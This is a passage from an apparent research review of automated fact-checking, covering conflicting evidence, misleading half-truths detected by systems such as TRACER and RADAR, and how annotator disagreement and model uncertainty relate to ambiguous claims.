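Models tend not to report disagreement between sources unless they are told to look for it. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from health and climate claims that had both supporting and refuting evidence. For a question about how much warming greenhouse gases cause, the sources gave 0.45°C and 0.8°C. With an ordinary prompt, eight models reported between 38% and 68% of the conflicts. Telling them to look for conflicts raised the figure by 8 to 28 percentage points, but made their answers to questions without conflicts slightly worse.

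Among the faulty responses that Nachshoni and colleagues examined, the most common fault was giving only one of the answers (42%). In 13%, the model invented something to reconcile the answers. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, are no longer current, but even a perfect model limited to a three-way verdict must choose one side or return Not Enough Evidence.

AVeriTeC's "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking" label can be criticized for combining two problems that need different remedies. When sources disagree about warming, the user needs both figures and some indication of which is better supported. If a speaker quotes one good year out of ten, the sources may all agree, but the user needs the figures for the other nine.

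Unclear wording in a claim can also make evidence appear to conflict. The police figures for Northport count only reported offences, while the household survey also picks up unreported ones, so both can be right. The claim doesn't specify whether it includes unreported crime. Usmanova and colleagues blame the mixed definition of the Conflicting label for some of the low scores, and describe a claim given that label even though its evidence showed only one side.

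A separate label for conflicting evidence is still useful if it applies only when sources disagree about the same reading of a claim. A verifier would first decide which reading is meant, or check each reading separately, and then compare the sources. For the Northport claim, it would return "Supported for reported crime; Refuted for crime that residents experienced", which leaves no conflict between the sources.

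Testing such a scheme would require new data. Only about 300 AVeriTeC claims have the current label, so splitting them into real disputes, selective quotation and unclear wording might leave around 100 of each across the training and test sets.

A narrower label would also be open to abuse, since anyone can publish a page that contradicts a well-established fact. If any disagreement triggered the label, a single fabricated article could move a claim from Refuted to Conflicting. The verifier therefore has to assess the quality of the sources before reporting that they conflict.

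## Accurate claims that mislead by what they imply or omit

When Mitt Romney accepted the Republican nomination for president in August 2012, he said that "this Obama economy has crushed the middle class" and that utility bills, among other costs, were higher. His campaign told PolitiFact that he meant electricity. In *Mitt Romney says utility prices have risen under Barack Obama*, Jacobson (2012) found that the average household price of electricity had risen by about 2.4% since 2009, and by 11% over a comparable three years under George W. Bush. A listener who heard only that bills were higher might blame Obama, without knowing that prices had risen much faster under his predecessor.

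A verifier given Romney's claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" and the electricity prices will return Supported, because the prices entail the claim. Finding the Bush figure as well would not change the verdict, because adding facts to a premise never undoes a logical entailment. Better search therefore cannot help a verifier that tests only the stated claim. Verifiers also have to test the conclusion that listeners are likely to draw.

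| Hypothesis | NLI label, given both electricity figures |
|---|---|
| Stated: electricity prices are higher under Obama | Entailment |
| Implied: Obama's policies made electricity prices rise | Neutral |

The second hypothesis is hard to test because nobody has written it down, and the claim omits the fact that would expose the problem.

Language models also miss omissions in tasks where they don't have to infer what a speaker meant. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether models could detect facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. One method of scoring the models' verdicts caught 46.9% of 32 omissions in a first trial. In a larger test, it caught 22.9% of 131 omissions and wrongly faulted 8.5% of the complete notes.

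### How TRACER looks for a missing fact

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes TRACER, a five-step system that reassesses the verdict of an existing verifier.

1. **Sort the evidence.** A small trained model compares each evidence sentence with the claim. It marks the sentence as "presented" if the claim states or clearly implies its content, and as "hidden" if not. For Romney's claim, the rise in electricity prices is presented and the Bush comparison is hidden.
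2. **Infer the intended conclusion.** A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reads the claim and the evidence and writes down what the claim suggests, in this case that Obama's economic policies are to blame for higher prices.
3. **List the assumptions.** A language model writes one to three yes-or-no questions that bear on the conclusion, then turns them into assumptions that the conclusion needs. One might be that prices rose faster under Obama than before him.
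4. **Test which assumptions matter.** TRACER asks the model whether the conclusion would become more likely, less likely or neither if an assumption were false. It drops the assumptions that make no difference. For the others, it looks for hidden sentences that support or contradict them, and calls these sentences critical hidden evidence.
5. **Reassess the verdict.** The model reads the critical evidence with the original verifier's reasoning and chooses True, Half-True, False or Unverifiable. If TRACER found no critical evidence, the original verdict stands.

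HiSS, a verifier that splits a claim into parts and checks each in turn, labelled the Romney claim True. TRACER found two sentences about the Bush years and changed the verdict to Half-True, which matched PolitiFact's rating.

The fourth step is meant to stop TRACER from flagging every omission. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented politician who says that unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this proves his policies are working. He leaves out that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, that many discouraged people were no longer counted as unemployed, and that hiring was strongest in hospitality and retail. Only the first two facts undermine his conclusion, so only those two are critical.

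### TRACER's results

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset they made from 14,994 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The 2,000 test claims date from 2020 to 2025. The table gives results for HiSS and for a plain prompt that asks a model to reason step by step.

| Verifier | Half-true precision | Half-true recall | Half-true F1 | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
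| HiSS | 53.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 78.3 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3 | 66.8 | 60.5 | 81.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 76.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5 | 79.3 | 60.2 | 78.5 |

The test set has 406 half-true claims. These percentages imply that HiSS found about 154 of them on its own and 271 with TRACER, while the number of other claims it wrongly called half-true rose from about 133 to 219. TRACER therefore added about 117 correct detections and 86 false ones.

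The 16-point rise in F1 is large partly because HiSS started low. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran HiSS with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-3.5 in *Debating the Unspoken*, and it scored 51.2 without TRACER and 61.5 with it. The score with TRACER was close to 60 in all three comparisons, so the gain depends mostly on how weak the original verifier was.

Tang and colleagues also added TRACER's parts to HiSS one at a time. The third column below is calculated from their other figures.

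| Version | Half-true F1 | Average F1 on True and False | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS alone | 44.4 | 67 | 59.4 |
| With the intended conclusion | 50.9 | 72 | 64.7 |
| With untested assumptions as well | 61.2 | 62 | 61.7 |
| With the test of which assumptions matter | 60.5 | 68 | 65.7 |

Listing assumptions without testing them raised half-true F1 by 10 points but made the verdicts on other claims much worse, because the system labeled too many claims as flawed. Adding the test in step 4 recovered more than half of that loss while barely lowering half-true F1. But a version that only inferred the conclusion came within a point of the full system on macro F1. This gap could easily be chance, because the True label accounts for a third of macro F1 and the test set has only 93 True claims.

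### What PolitiFact-Hidden counts as a half-truth

Tang and colleagues took the evidence in PolitiFact-Hidden from the fact-check articles themselves, removing only the paragraphs that explain the rating. TRACER's two critical sentences on utility prices come from a section of Jacobson's article about whether the increases were unique to Obama. A journalist had already identified and researched the omission that mattered, so TRACER only had to recognise the result. A system searching the web for "utility bills under Obama" might never find prices from 2006.

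PolitiFact's ruling also influenced the data in other ways. GPT-4o-mini received the ruling as input when it selected relevant evidence sentences, and it used the rulings to derive the intended conclusions for training.

Always answering False would give an accuracy of about 75% on the test claims, so an accuracy of 81.9% is only a modest improvement. Fewer than 5% of the claims are True, and HiSS with TRACER had an F1 of only 46.6 on them.

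The dataset's labels are debatable because researchers disagree about how to merge PolitiFact's six ratings into three. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of half-truths, grouped two of the six differently.

| PolitiFact rating | Label in PolitiFact-Hidden | Label in Singamsetty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| Mostly True | Half-True | True |
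| Half True | Half-True | Half-True |
| Mostly False | False | Half-True |
| False | False | False |
| Pants on Fire | False | False |

The more serious disagreement is over Mostly False. PolitiFact uses this rating for claims that ignore critical facts, a definition Adair (2011) kept when renaming the rating in *A change in the meter*. That definition is very close to TRACER's own idea of critical hidden evidence, yet Tang and colleagues treat Mostly False as a sign of conflicting evidence and merge it into False. A system that identifies the ignored facts in such a claim and labels it Half-True is therefore marked wrong.

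The Half-True label also covers claims that are partly wrong, so a correct Half-True verdict does not prove that the system found an omission. Jacobson checked Romney's claim about "utility bills" against six kinds of utility and found that prices had risen for four but fallen for natural gas and telephone. The ruling cites this as well as the Bush comparison. A verifier could therefore reach Half-True just by checking all six, without considering who was to blame.

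A cleaner test would use only fully accurate claims, some misleading and some not, and have people label which missing facts matter.

### RADAR's debate between two agents

TRACER needs the full evidence from the fact-check, whereas Tang, Zhang and colleagues designed their 2026 system, RADAR, to work with whatever a search returns. RADAR retrieves 20 passages from the dataset's collection of 41,952 documents. Some of the passages are irrelevant, and the important one may be missing.

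Two agents, both run by the same language model, then debate the claim using those passages. The "Politician" is told to build the strongest case for the claim that the evidence allows, and the "Scientist" is told to look for missing context, weak support and selective framing. They make opening statements, rebut each other and sum up. A third agent, the "Judge", labels the claim True, Half-True or False and gives a reason.

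The Judge can end the debate early. After each round it estimates the probability that it has heard enough, and RADAR calculates:

stop margin = p(stop) − p(continue)

RADAR ends the debate only if the Judge's probability for stopping exceeds its probability for continuing by at least a set margin and its leading verdict is probable enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, the required margin was 0.2 and the required verdict probability was 0.9. If the Judge gives 0.65 to stopping and 0.35 to continuing, the margin of 0.30 is high enough, but the debate continues if the leading verdict has a probability of only 0.70. The second threshold is meant to keep RADAR from deciding unclear cases too early. Early stopping reduced the text the system generated by about 15% with Llama 3 8B but by less than 2% with Qwen.

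One test claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had sold his 1996 Olympic medal at auction to help Ukrainian children. He did so in 2012, but people who read the claim after Russia's 2022 invasion may think he was responding to the war. A single agent and a debate between an "Advocate" and a "Critic" both produced the verdict True, even though the Critic pointed out the date. When the debate included the Politician and the Scientist, the Judge chose Half-True because of the implied timing.

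The next table compares systems that all used GPT-4o-mini. D2D is another debate system, with agents assigned to argue for and against a claim.

| System | Evidence | Accuracy | Half-true F1 | False F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS with TRACER | Full | 77.8 | 61.5 | 86.5 |
| RADAR | Full | 83.6 | 61.1 | 92.0 |
| D2D | Retrieved | 63.0 | 39.7 | 76.5 |
| RADAR with a single agent | Retrieved | 58.4 | 41.5 | 70.2 |
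| RADAR | Retrieved | 77.7 | 56.5 | 87.6 |

With full evidence, RADAR detects half-truths no better than TRACER, and its higher accuracy comes mainly from its results on False claims. Its advantage is that its half-true F1 drops by fewer than five points when it has to search for evidence. That search is still much easier than one on the open web, because the collection is fixed and was assembled for these claims. On AVeriTeC, where the label closest to half-true combines cherry-picking with conflicting evidence, RADAR's F1 for that label was only 24.

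A more useful measure for a fact-checker is how often a system labels a half-truth True, and how often it faults a claim that has nothing wrong with it. Tang and colleagues report these counts for Qwen with retrieved evidence. FIRE is a system that keeps searching until it can give a verdict.

| System | Half-truths labelled True (of 406) | True claims labelled Half-True (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 155 (38%) | 9 (10%) |
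| D2D | 71 (17%) | 39 (42%) |
| RADAR | 45 (11%) | 31 (33%) |

RADAR misses the fewest half-truths but gives a lower rating to a third of the claims that PolitiFact rated True. These errors lower its score only a little on a test with so few True claims, but they would matter a lot where true claims are more common. Suppose a platform checked 1,000 ordinary posts, of which 800 were true, 100 half-true and 100 false. At the same error rates, RADAR would label about 347 of them Half-True, and only 64 of those would be half-truths.

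Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the debating agents can raise minor objections to sound claims. Adding more agents seems to make this worse. On a sample of 150 claims, adding a "Journalist" agent lowered F1 on True claims from 46.8 to 30.0, although the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

They also read 50 of RADAR's mistakes. In 28, the system had overlooked an explicit number, date or limit in the claim. In another 15, it had interpreted a key term differently from one round to the next, so unclear wording can cause errors in a debate as well as in a single verdict. The Judge's instructions may not help either, because they include questions about whether the claim fits "universal human values" and how it would affect families, which have no bearing on whether the claim is accurate or complete.

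All these tests used small or old models, so a leading model of late 2026 might do considerably better.

### Other ways to find what a claim leaves out

ClaimDecomp, a 2022 method by Jifan Chen, Aniruddh Sriram, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett, breaks a claim into literal and implied questions. For Romney's claim, a literal question would be whether electricity prices rose after 2009, and an implied one would be whether they rose faster than before. The third step of TRACER builds on this idea. The questions let users see which implications the system attributes to the claim and ignore any question they find unfair, but the questions don't determine how the answers should affect the verdict.

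Singamsetty and colleagues tried to repair half-truths by editing them. Their system finds the part of a claim that fits the evidence worst, removes it and has a language model fill the gap from the evidence. For example, one claim was that renovating the Dolphins' stadium would create more than 4,000 new local jobs. According to the evidence, the jobs were tied to a 25-month building project and included temporary positions. The edited claim was "The Dolphins stadium renovation will create temporary jobs."

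That edit drops the figure of 4,000 and suggests that all the jobs are temporary, which the evidence doesn't establish. Singamsetty and colleagues report that 85% of edited claims became true, but they measured this with their own classifier, which had also helped to choose the best edit. Two people who rated 100 of the edits gave them an average of 2.3 out of 3 for correctness.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, compare a news item with other coverage of the same events. Their system, OmiGraph, collects related articles from the three days before the item appeared. A language model compares passages from the item and the articles, then notes what the item left out and why, for example to play down a political motive. A neural network uses these notes to label the item as real news or misinformation. Adding OmiGraph to a standard text classifier raised macro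 F1 from 71.1 to 75.3 on English posts and from 78.5 to 84.1 on Chinese ones.

Much of that gain does not depend on finding a real omission. When the language model was given no articles and had to guess what the English posts might have left out, macro F1 was still between 73.4 and 74.2. The system may partly be learning which kinds of post a language model tends to treat as suspect.

*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that has a model write out the missing fact instead of the reason for omitting it. The model compares each sentence of a post with each of three related articles, then writes a short phrase stating a fact that the article contains and the sentence lacks, or reports that there is none. Li and colleagues report macro F1 scores 2.56 points higher than OmiGraph's in English and 2.84 points higher in Chinese.

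Those margins are doubtful because Li and colleagues copied OmiGraph's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model, and because some of the English figures cannot be right. With only two labels, accuracy can never exceed the higher F1 score, yet the reported accuracy is 80.8 and the F1 scores are 79.3 and 78.0. The copied OmiGraph figures have the same problem.

Both systems also label posts only as "real" or "misinformation", so their scores don't show whether they are catching accurate posts that omit something or outright fabrications. One of OmiGraph's showcase examples is an accusation that Chicago officials have an official policy of protecting criminal immigrants who prey on residents. The accusation is contested, and adding a missing fact would not make it fair.

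### The objection to inferring intent

Any method that looks for an implied conclusion risks attributing to speakers something they did not say. PolitiFact faced this problem in January 2012, when Obama said in his State of the Union address that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months, and that the previous year's total was the highest since 2005. Jacobson (2012), in *Have private-sector jobs grown by 3 million in 22 months*, found both statements correct.

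PolitiFact first rated Obama's claim Half True because it thought he was crediting his own policies, and economists consider a president's policies only one factor in job growth. It based this reading mainly on an earlier sentence about jobs lost "before our policies were in full effect". The next morning it decided it had read too much into his words and changed the rating to Mostly True. Adair (2012), in *Tuning the Truth-O-Meter*, writes that he and two colleagues had each switched between the two ratings before the decision.

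Adair also explains why PolitiFact considers implied credit and blame. In its early years it rated such claims literally, so a governor who said jobs had grown during his term got a True rating if the numbers were right. The editors later concluded that they were avoiding the point the speaker most wanted to make.

Critics on the left and the right think the literal approach was better. HuffPost's *Politifact Backtracks After Fact Check Wreck* (2012) insisted that Obama's statement was "just true". Truthout's *The Whole Truth* argued that he hadn't taken credit, and that "a fact is still a fact" even if he had. From the right, The Federalist (2016) mocked fact-checkers who use "extenuating facts" to mark down accurate claims and then excuse similar claims by Democrats.

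PolitiFact's correction to Obama's rating would not show up in PolitiFact-Hidden, because the dataset labels both Half True and Mostly True claims as Half-True. A system that read too much into his statement, as PolitiFact first did, would lose no points for it.

A related objection is that every claim omits something, even in honest reporting. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the omissions in 1,000 news items and found that simplifying a complex issue was more common in real news than in misinformation.

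The usual reply is that only omissions that would change the conclusion count. This is a sensible rule, and it correctly excludes the hospitality jobs in the unemployment example. But it works only if people agree on what the conclusion is. For the electricity claim, the importance of the Bush comparison depends on what the listener concludes:

| What a listener might conclude | Effect of learning that prices rose faster under Bush |
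|---|---|
| Electricity costs more than it did in 2009 | None |
| Electricity prices rose unusually fast under Obama | Refutes it |
| Obama's policies raised electricity prices | Weakens it without refuting it |

TRACER's tests do not establish which of these conclusions is the right one to check. Two people reviewed 100 of the intended conclusions in the dataset and nearly always agreed with the model's assessment of their quality. However, a conclusion counted as plausible if the claim did not contradict it, so all three conclusions in the table would count as plausible.

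No one labeled which omissions were critical, either. A language model selects them in step 4, and the experiments score only the final verdict. The best evidence that the step works is that verdicts on True and False claims improved when Tang and colleagues added it. This suggests that the step filters out many objections PolitiFact would not have made, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones would change a reader's mind.

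Tang and colleagues are also inconsistent about what "intent" means. They define it as the message a claim is likely to convey to the reader, but they prompt the model for the understanding that the speaker "wants to shape". The two can differ, as with the accurate news story about the doctor who died after his vaccination. The first definition is better for fact-checking because researchers can test it without knowing anyone's motives.

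Researchers could show one group the claim alone and another the claim with the omitted fact, then ask everyone whether Obama's policies had raised electricity prices. If 60% of the first group said yes and only 35% of the second, the omission would matter. A third group could see the claim with an irrelevant fact, to check whether any extra sentence has the same effect. Repeating this for a few hundred claims would show whether TRACER selects the omissions that mislead people.

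More context would make some inferences safer. Romney blamed "this Obama economy" in the sentence before he mentioned utility bills, so PolitiFact hardly had to guess at his meaning. But context doesn't always help. PolitiFact's editors had the full text of Obama's address and still couldn't agree on what he was implying.

A verifier can avoid much of the objection by reporting the stated claim and the possible inference separately. For Romney's claim, it could give listeners the missing fact without accusing him of anything by returning, "The claim is supported for electricity. Prices rose faster under Bush, so the increase alone does not show that Obama's policies caused it."

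## Annotator disagreement, model confidence and disputed labels

Annotators who label training data often disagree, as PolitiFact's editors did over Obama's speech. A developer then has to discard the item, keep the majority's label or keep all the votes. The best choice depends on why the annotators disagreed.

Researchers often treat ambiguity, disagreement and uncertainty as one thing. But ambiguity is a property of a text, disagreement is a property of the people who labelled it, and uncertainty is a property of a model's probabilities. Any of them can occur without the others:

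| Situation | Ambiguous text? | Annotators disagree? | Model unsure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five annotators all read "All the vaccines don't protect" as "not all", and so does the model | Yes | No | No |
| Two of five annotators overlook the word "not" in a clear claim | No | Yes | No |
| The model's training data barely covered the subject of a clear claim | No | No | Yes |

In *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), Tang, Tomov and colleagues use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model whose training data covered only the later film may answer with full confidence even though the question is ambiguous. They found that larger models could give more of the valid answers to such questions, but even the best model missed many of them. A confident verdict is therefore weak evidence that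 a claim has only one meaning.

### Noise, a distribution or a symptom

Early NLI datasets, including Bowman and colleagues', treated disagreement as noise and kept only the majority label. Glockner and colleagues cite several studies that challenged this practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued in 2019 that people often reach conflicting but valid judgements about the same pair of sentences. In 2020, Nie, Zhou and Bansal released ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each pair. Increasing the number of votes from five to 100 reduces the margin of error on a 60/40 split from roughly 40 points either way to about 10.

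People who accept that such splits between annotators are real still disagree about what to do with them. Some train a model to predict the distribution of votes. Others look for the cause of the split, as Liu and colleagues did when they had annotators label each reading of an ambiguous sentence separately.

Many developers still remove disagreement, because a test is easier to score when each item has one right answer. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Cresta did this for AI-written claims about customer service calls. One claim was that a customer was frustrated. She had said only that she was concerned about a card that hadn't arrived, and annotators disagreed about whether that counted as frustration.

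With no guidelines, two annotators had an agreement of 0.28. Agreement rose to 0.58 with guidelines that split each claim into parts and specified the evidence each part needed. The team then discussed the remaining disagreements and dropped 84 claims that people could reasonably judge either way, which left 410 claims and an agreement of 0.82.

The first increase suggests that much of the disagreement came from people applying different standards, which guidelines can fix. The second is less impressive because agreement always rises when a team removes the items people disagree about, and Cresta's customers will presumably still receive claims like the one about frustration.

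A close vote can also be a poor sign of ambiguity. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims have two readings, which people choose 60/40, and that the other 950 are clear. Five people label each claim as Supported or Refuted. The number of 3–2 votes depends heavily on how often they mislabel clear claims:

| Error rate on clear claims | 3–2 votes on clear claims | 3–2 votes on ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|
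| 10% | 77 | 29 |
| 3% | 8 | 29 |

Close votes come mostly from mistakes when annotators are careless, but mostly from ambiguity when they are careful. AmbiFC's error rate of about 3% therefore supports Glockner and colleagues' view that disagreement among its annotators reflects "ambiguity rather than noise". Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence that disagreement in AmbiEnt comes from ambiguity, because clarifying the sentences removed most of it, while disagreement caused by random mistakes would have remained.

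### Why confidence is a poor guide to ambiguity

A verifier's probabilities are not enough to identify disputed claims. If it gives 0.60 to Supported and 0.40 to Refuted, those numbers may reflect uncertainty about the answer or a correct prediction of how readers will split. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no calculation based on these probabilities alone can tell the two cases apart.

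They separate the spread in the correct answers themselves, known as aleatoric uncertainty, from the model's own error, known as epistemic uncertainty. The error is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true shares:

error = sum over all answers of: true share × log₂(true share ÷ predicted probability)

If only one answer is correct, the error is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to that answer. The table applies the formula to a clear claim and to the vaccine post, whose readers split 60/40. Entropy and error are both in bits.

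| True shares (Supported / Refuted) | Verifier's probabilities | Entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.97 | 0 |

For the clear claim, the less certain prediction is also less accurate. For the vaccine post, the certain prediction has a large error and the uncertain one is perfect. It is impossible to tell from the entropy alone which case applies.

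Tomov and colleagues also explain why entropy works when there is just one correct answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the correct one. Low entropy is less reliable because a model can be confidently wrong, though this can't happen very often if its average error is low. Both arguments fail when several answers are correct.

*Position*, a 2026 paper, argues more broadly that most of these measures test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct, so they miss any mistake the model makes every time. This is a real weakness, but Tomov and colleagues' result limits how common such mistakes can be when a model is accurate and each question has one answer.

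Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. Three models asked to name one component of the fire triangle might answer heat, fuel and oxygen respectively, each with complete confidence. The models disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their predictions is perfect if the three answers are equally correct.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known true share for each answer. They estimated the shares by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They then compared pairs of questions and checked how often each uncertainty measure gave the higher score to the question with the larger error. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

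| Questions | All measures and models | Ensemble of three models |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer (TriviaQA) | 65–91% | 85–87% |
| Several correct answers (based on MAQA) | 49–65% | 50–51% |
| Several correct answers (based on AmbigQA) | 56–67% | 58–60% |

The Wikipedia counts are a questionable standard because they measure how often people write about a fact. Twice as many mentions would not make Elsa a more correct answer than Anna. Two other text collections gave similar shares, but this shows only that the counting was consistent. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and none of the questions came from fact-checking. The proof does not depend on the counts, models or questions, and it applies equally to verdicts.

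Tomov and colleagues use "ambiguity" for any question with several correct answers, and they set out to study cases that better wording can't fix. Unclear wording is easier to handle in one way, because a system can clarify it. The proof doesn't cover Lee, Yoon and Lee's method, because that method uses the model's answers to clarified versions of a question as well as to the original.

Yang and colleagues reported earlier, in 2025, that entropy and consistency remained useful on questions with several answers, which seems to conflict with these findings. The measures may still have worked because the models were asked to list all the correct answers, which made the full list the only right response.

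### Adding an estimate of ambiguity

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to make uncertainty measures more useful by telling a system which questions were probably ambiguous. They trained one classifier to estimate the probability *a* that a question was ambiguous. They also trained two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combined them:

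predicted error = (1 − *a*) × prediction for clear questions + *a* × prediction for ambiguous questions

They scored each version on how well it chose which answers to reject, with 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Uncertainty measure | Questions | Alone | With estimated ambiguity | With true ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
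| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Six measures combined | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Six measures combined | AmbigQA | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. The ambiguity estimate improved semantic entropy considerably but barely improved the six measures combined.

Estimated ambiguity helped semantic entropy more than the true labels did, which is odd. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the ambiguity classifier also used other information about the model's answers, such as the number of distinct answers, which may help predict errors whether or not a question is ambiguous. The researchers also tuned their models on the same data they used for these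 scores, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

Their own example suggests that the classifier was not very good at recognising ambiguity. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two defensible answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Semantic entropy alone gave a 74% chance that the model's answer was wrong, and adding the ambiguity estimate lowered this to almost zero. But the classifier estimated the probability of ambiguity at 0.53 for this question and 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

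### Training a verifier on the votes

Glockner and colleagues trained verifiers to predict how annotators would vote. One AmbiFC item pairs the claim "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK" with evidence that the coins occasionally turn up in circulation in Britain. Of seven annotators, one chose Supported, four chose Neutral and two chose Refuted, so the soft label is 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29.

During training, software adjusts the verifier to reduce a number called the loss. With a single label, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the verifier gave to that label. With a soft label, the software calculates this for every verdict and weights each result by its share of the votes:

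loss = −(sum over verdicts of: share of votes × ln(predicted probability))

The two methods favour different predictions for the Gibraltar claim:

| Predicted probabilities (Supported, Neutral, Refuted) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Training on the majority label pushes the verifier's probability for Neutral towards 100%, while training on the soft label pushes its probability for each label towards that label's share of the annotators' votes.

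A verifier trained this way needs a score that compares its probabilities with the votes. Glockner and colleagues' strictest measure, the distribution score, is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. For the confident prediction in the table:

- Differences: |0.14 − 0.05| + |0.57 − 0.90| + |0.29 − 0.05| = 0.66
- Score: 1 − 0.66 / 2 = 0.67

This means the verifier put a third of its probability on the wrong verdict. Its score of 0.67 is lower than the 0.76 that a program would get on this item by giving each verdict a probability of one third, without reading the claim. Distribution scores therefore mean little without a baseline. On the whole AmbiFC test set, predicting the average vote for every item scores 0.597.

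Glockner and colleagues compared several ways of training DeBERTaV3, a language model much smaller than today's LLMs. One version used the whole passage, while the other first selected the sentences that looked like evidence and used only those.

| Training method | Whole passage | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| Single label, with temperature scaling | 0.783 | 0.795 |
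| Several labels allowed per item | 0.795 | 0.782 |
| Soft labels | 0.826 | 0.826 |

Temperature scaling divides a verifier's scores by a constant before softmax converts them into probabilities. For a claim with scores of 4.0, 0.5 and −1.0, a constant of 2 would lower the highest probability from 0.96 to about 0.80. Scaling of this kind makes every prediction less confident but can't identify which claims people disagree about. Even so, it achieved about 30% of the gain from soft labels in one version and about half in the other. The rest of the gain suggests that the verifier learned something about which claims are disputed.

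When Glockner and colleagues gave the verifier the sentences humans had marked as evidence, the soft-label score rose to 0.867, so finding the right sentences was still a problem.

They also tested whether a verifier needs to see disputed items during training. They trained one version only on the pairs that no annotator had flagged as uncertain and another on all the pairs.

| Test pairs | Trained on unflagged pairs only | Trained on all pairs |
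|---|---|---|
| Flagged as uncertain | 0.642 | 0.751 |
| Not flagged | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| All | 0.781 | 0.826 |

Leaving out disputed items, as FEVER and FECT did, may thus make a verifier worse at handling them. Some of the improvement from training on all the pairs may come from having more data, since flagged pairs make up about half the dataset. Training on all the pairs also slightly reduced performance on unflagged ones.

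The soft-label verifier still tended to miss disagreement about Refuted. Its predicted probability for this verdict was off by 0.19 on average when at least one annotator had chosen it, compared with 0.04 when none had. This matters for misleading content because a minority of readers who take a claim in its false sense may be the people fact-checkers most need to reach.

Users also can't determine from vote shares which verdicts are defensible. For one of their other measures, Glockner and colleagues counted a verdict as valid if at least 20% of annotators had chosen it. By this rule, the valid verdicts for the Gibraltar claim are Neutral and Refuted, because only one person in seven chose Supported. But the evidence suggests that shops sometimes take the coins, so the claim is Supported if "can" means that this happens in practice. If "can" means that the law allows it, the verdict is Neutral,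 because the evidence doesn't settle that question. The Refuted votes may have come from people who drew on outside knowledge. The threshold is also arbitrary for small groups, since a single vote makes a verdict valid if five people voted but not if seven did.

### When the recorded label may be wrong

On AmbiFC's uncertain pairs, the best single label matches only 67% of the annotators' votes. A verifier that predicted this label every time would have perfect accuracy but still contradict about a third of the votes. Researchers have to decide what counts as a mistake on such pairs before they count a verifier's mistakes.

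Seo and colleagues searched their 1,749 items for disputed and wrong labels. Four LLMs first judged every item. If at least one of them contradicted the recorded label, another model checked whether its argument was complete, logical and faithful to the document. This left 344 items, which the researchers read themselves, two people to an item:

- 159 items were ambiguous (9.1% of the 1,749).
- 117 had the wrong label (6.7%).
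- In 68, the label was right and the model was wrong.

So when a strong model made a good case against the recorded label, it was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and put all the unambiguous items into a test set called ClearFacts. They put the ambiguous ones into another, called GrayFacts, and sorted them by type:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
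| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document gives only a person's surname, and the statement gives the full name |
| Linguistic: the wording is ambiguous or vague | 29.6% | A betting firm said that a tweet was a joke and that it had meant no offence. The statement says it apologised |
| Knowledge: the verdict depends on a fact that the document leaves out | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the statement says the language has the Spanish letter ñ |
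| Numerical: the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3, and the statement says 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

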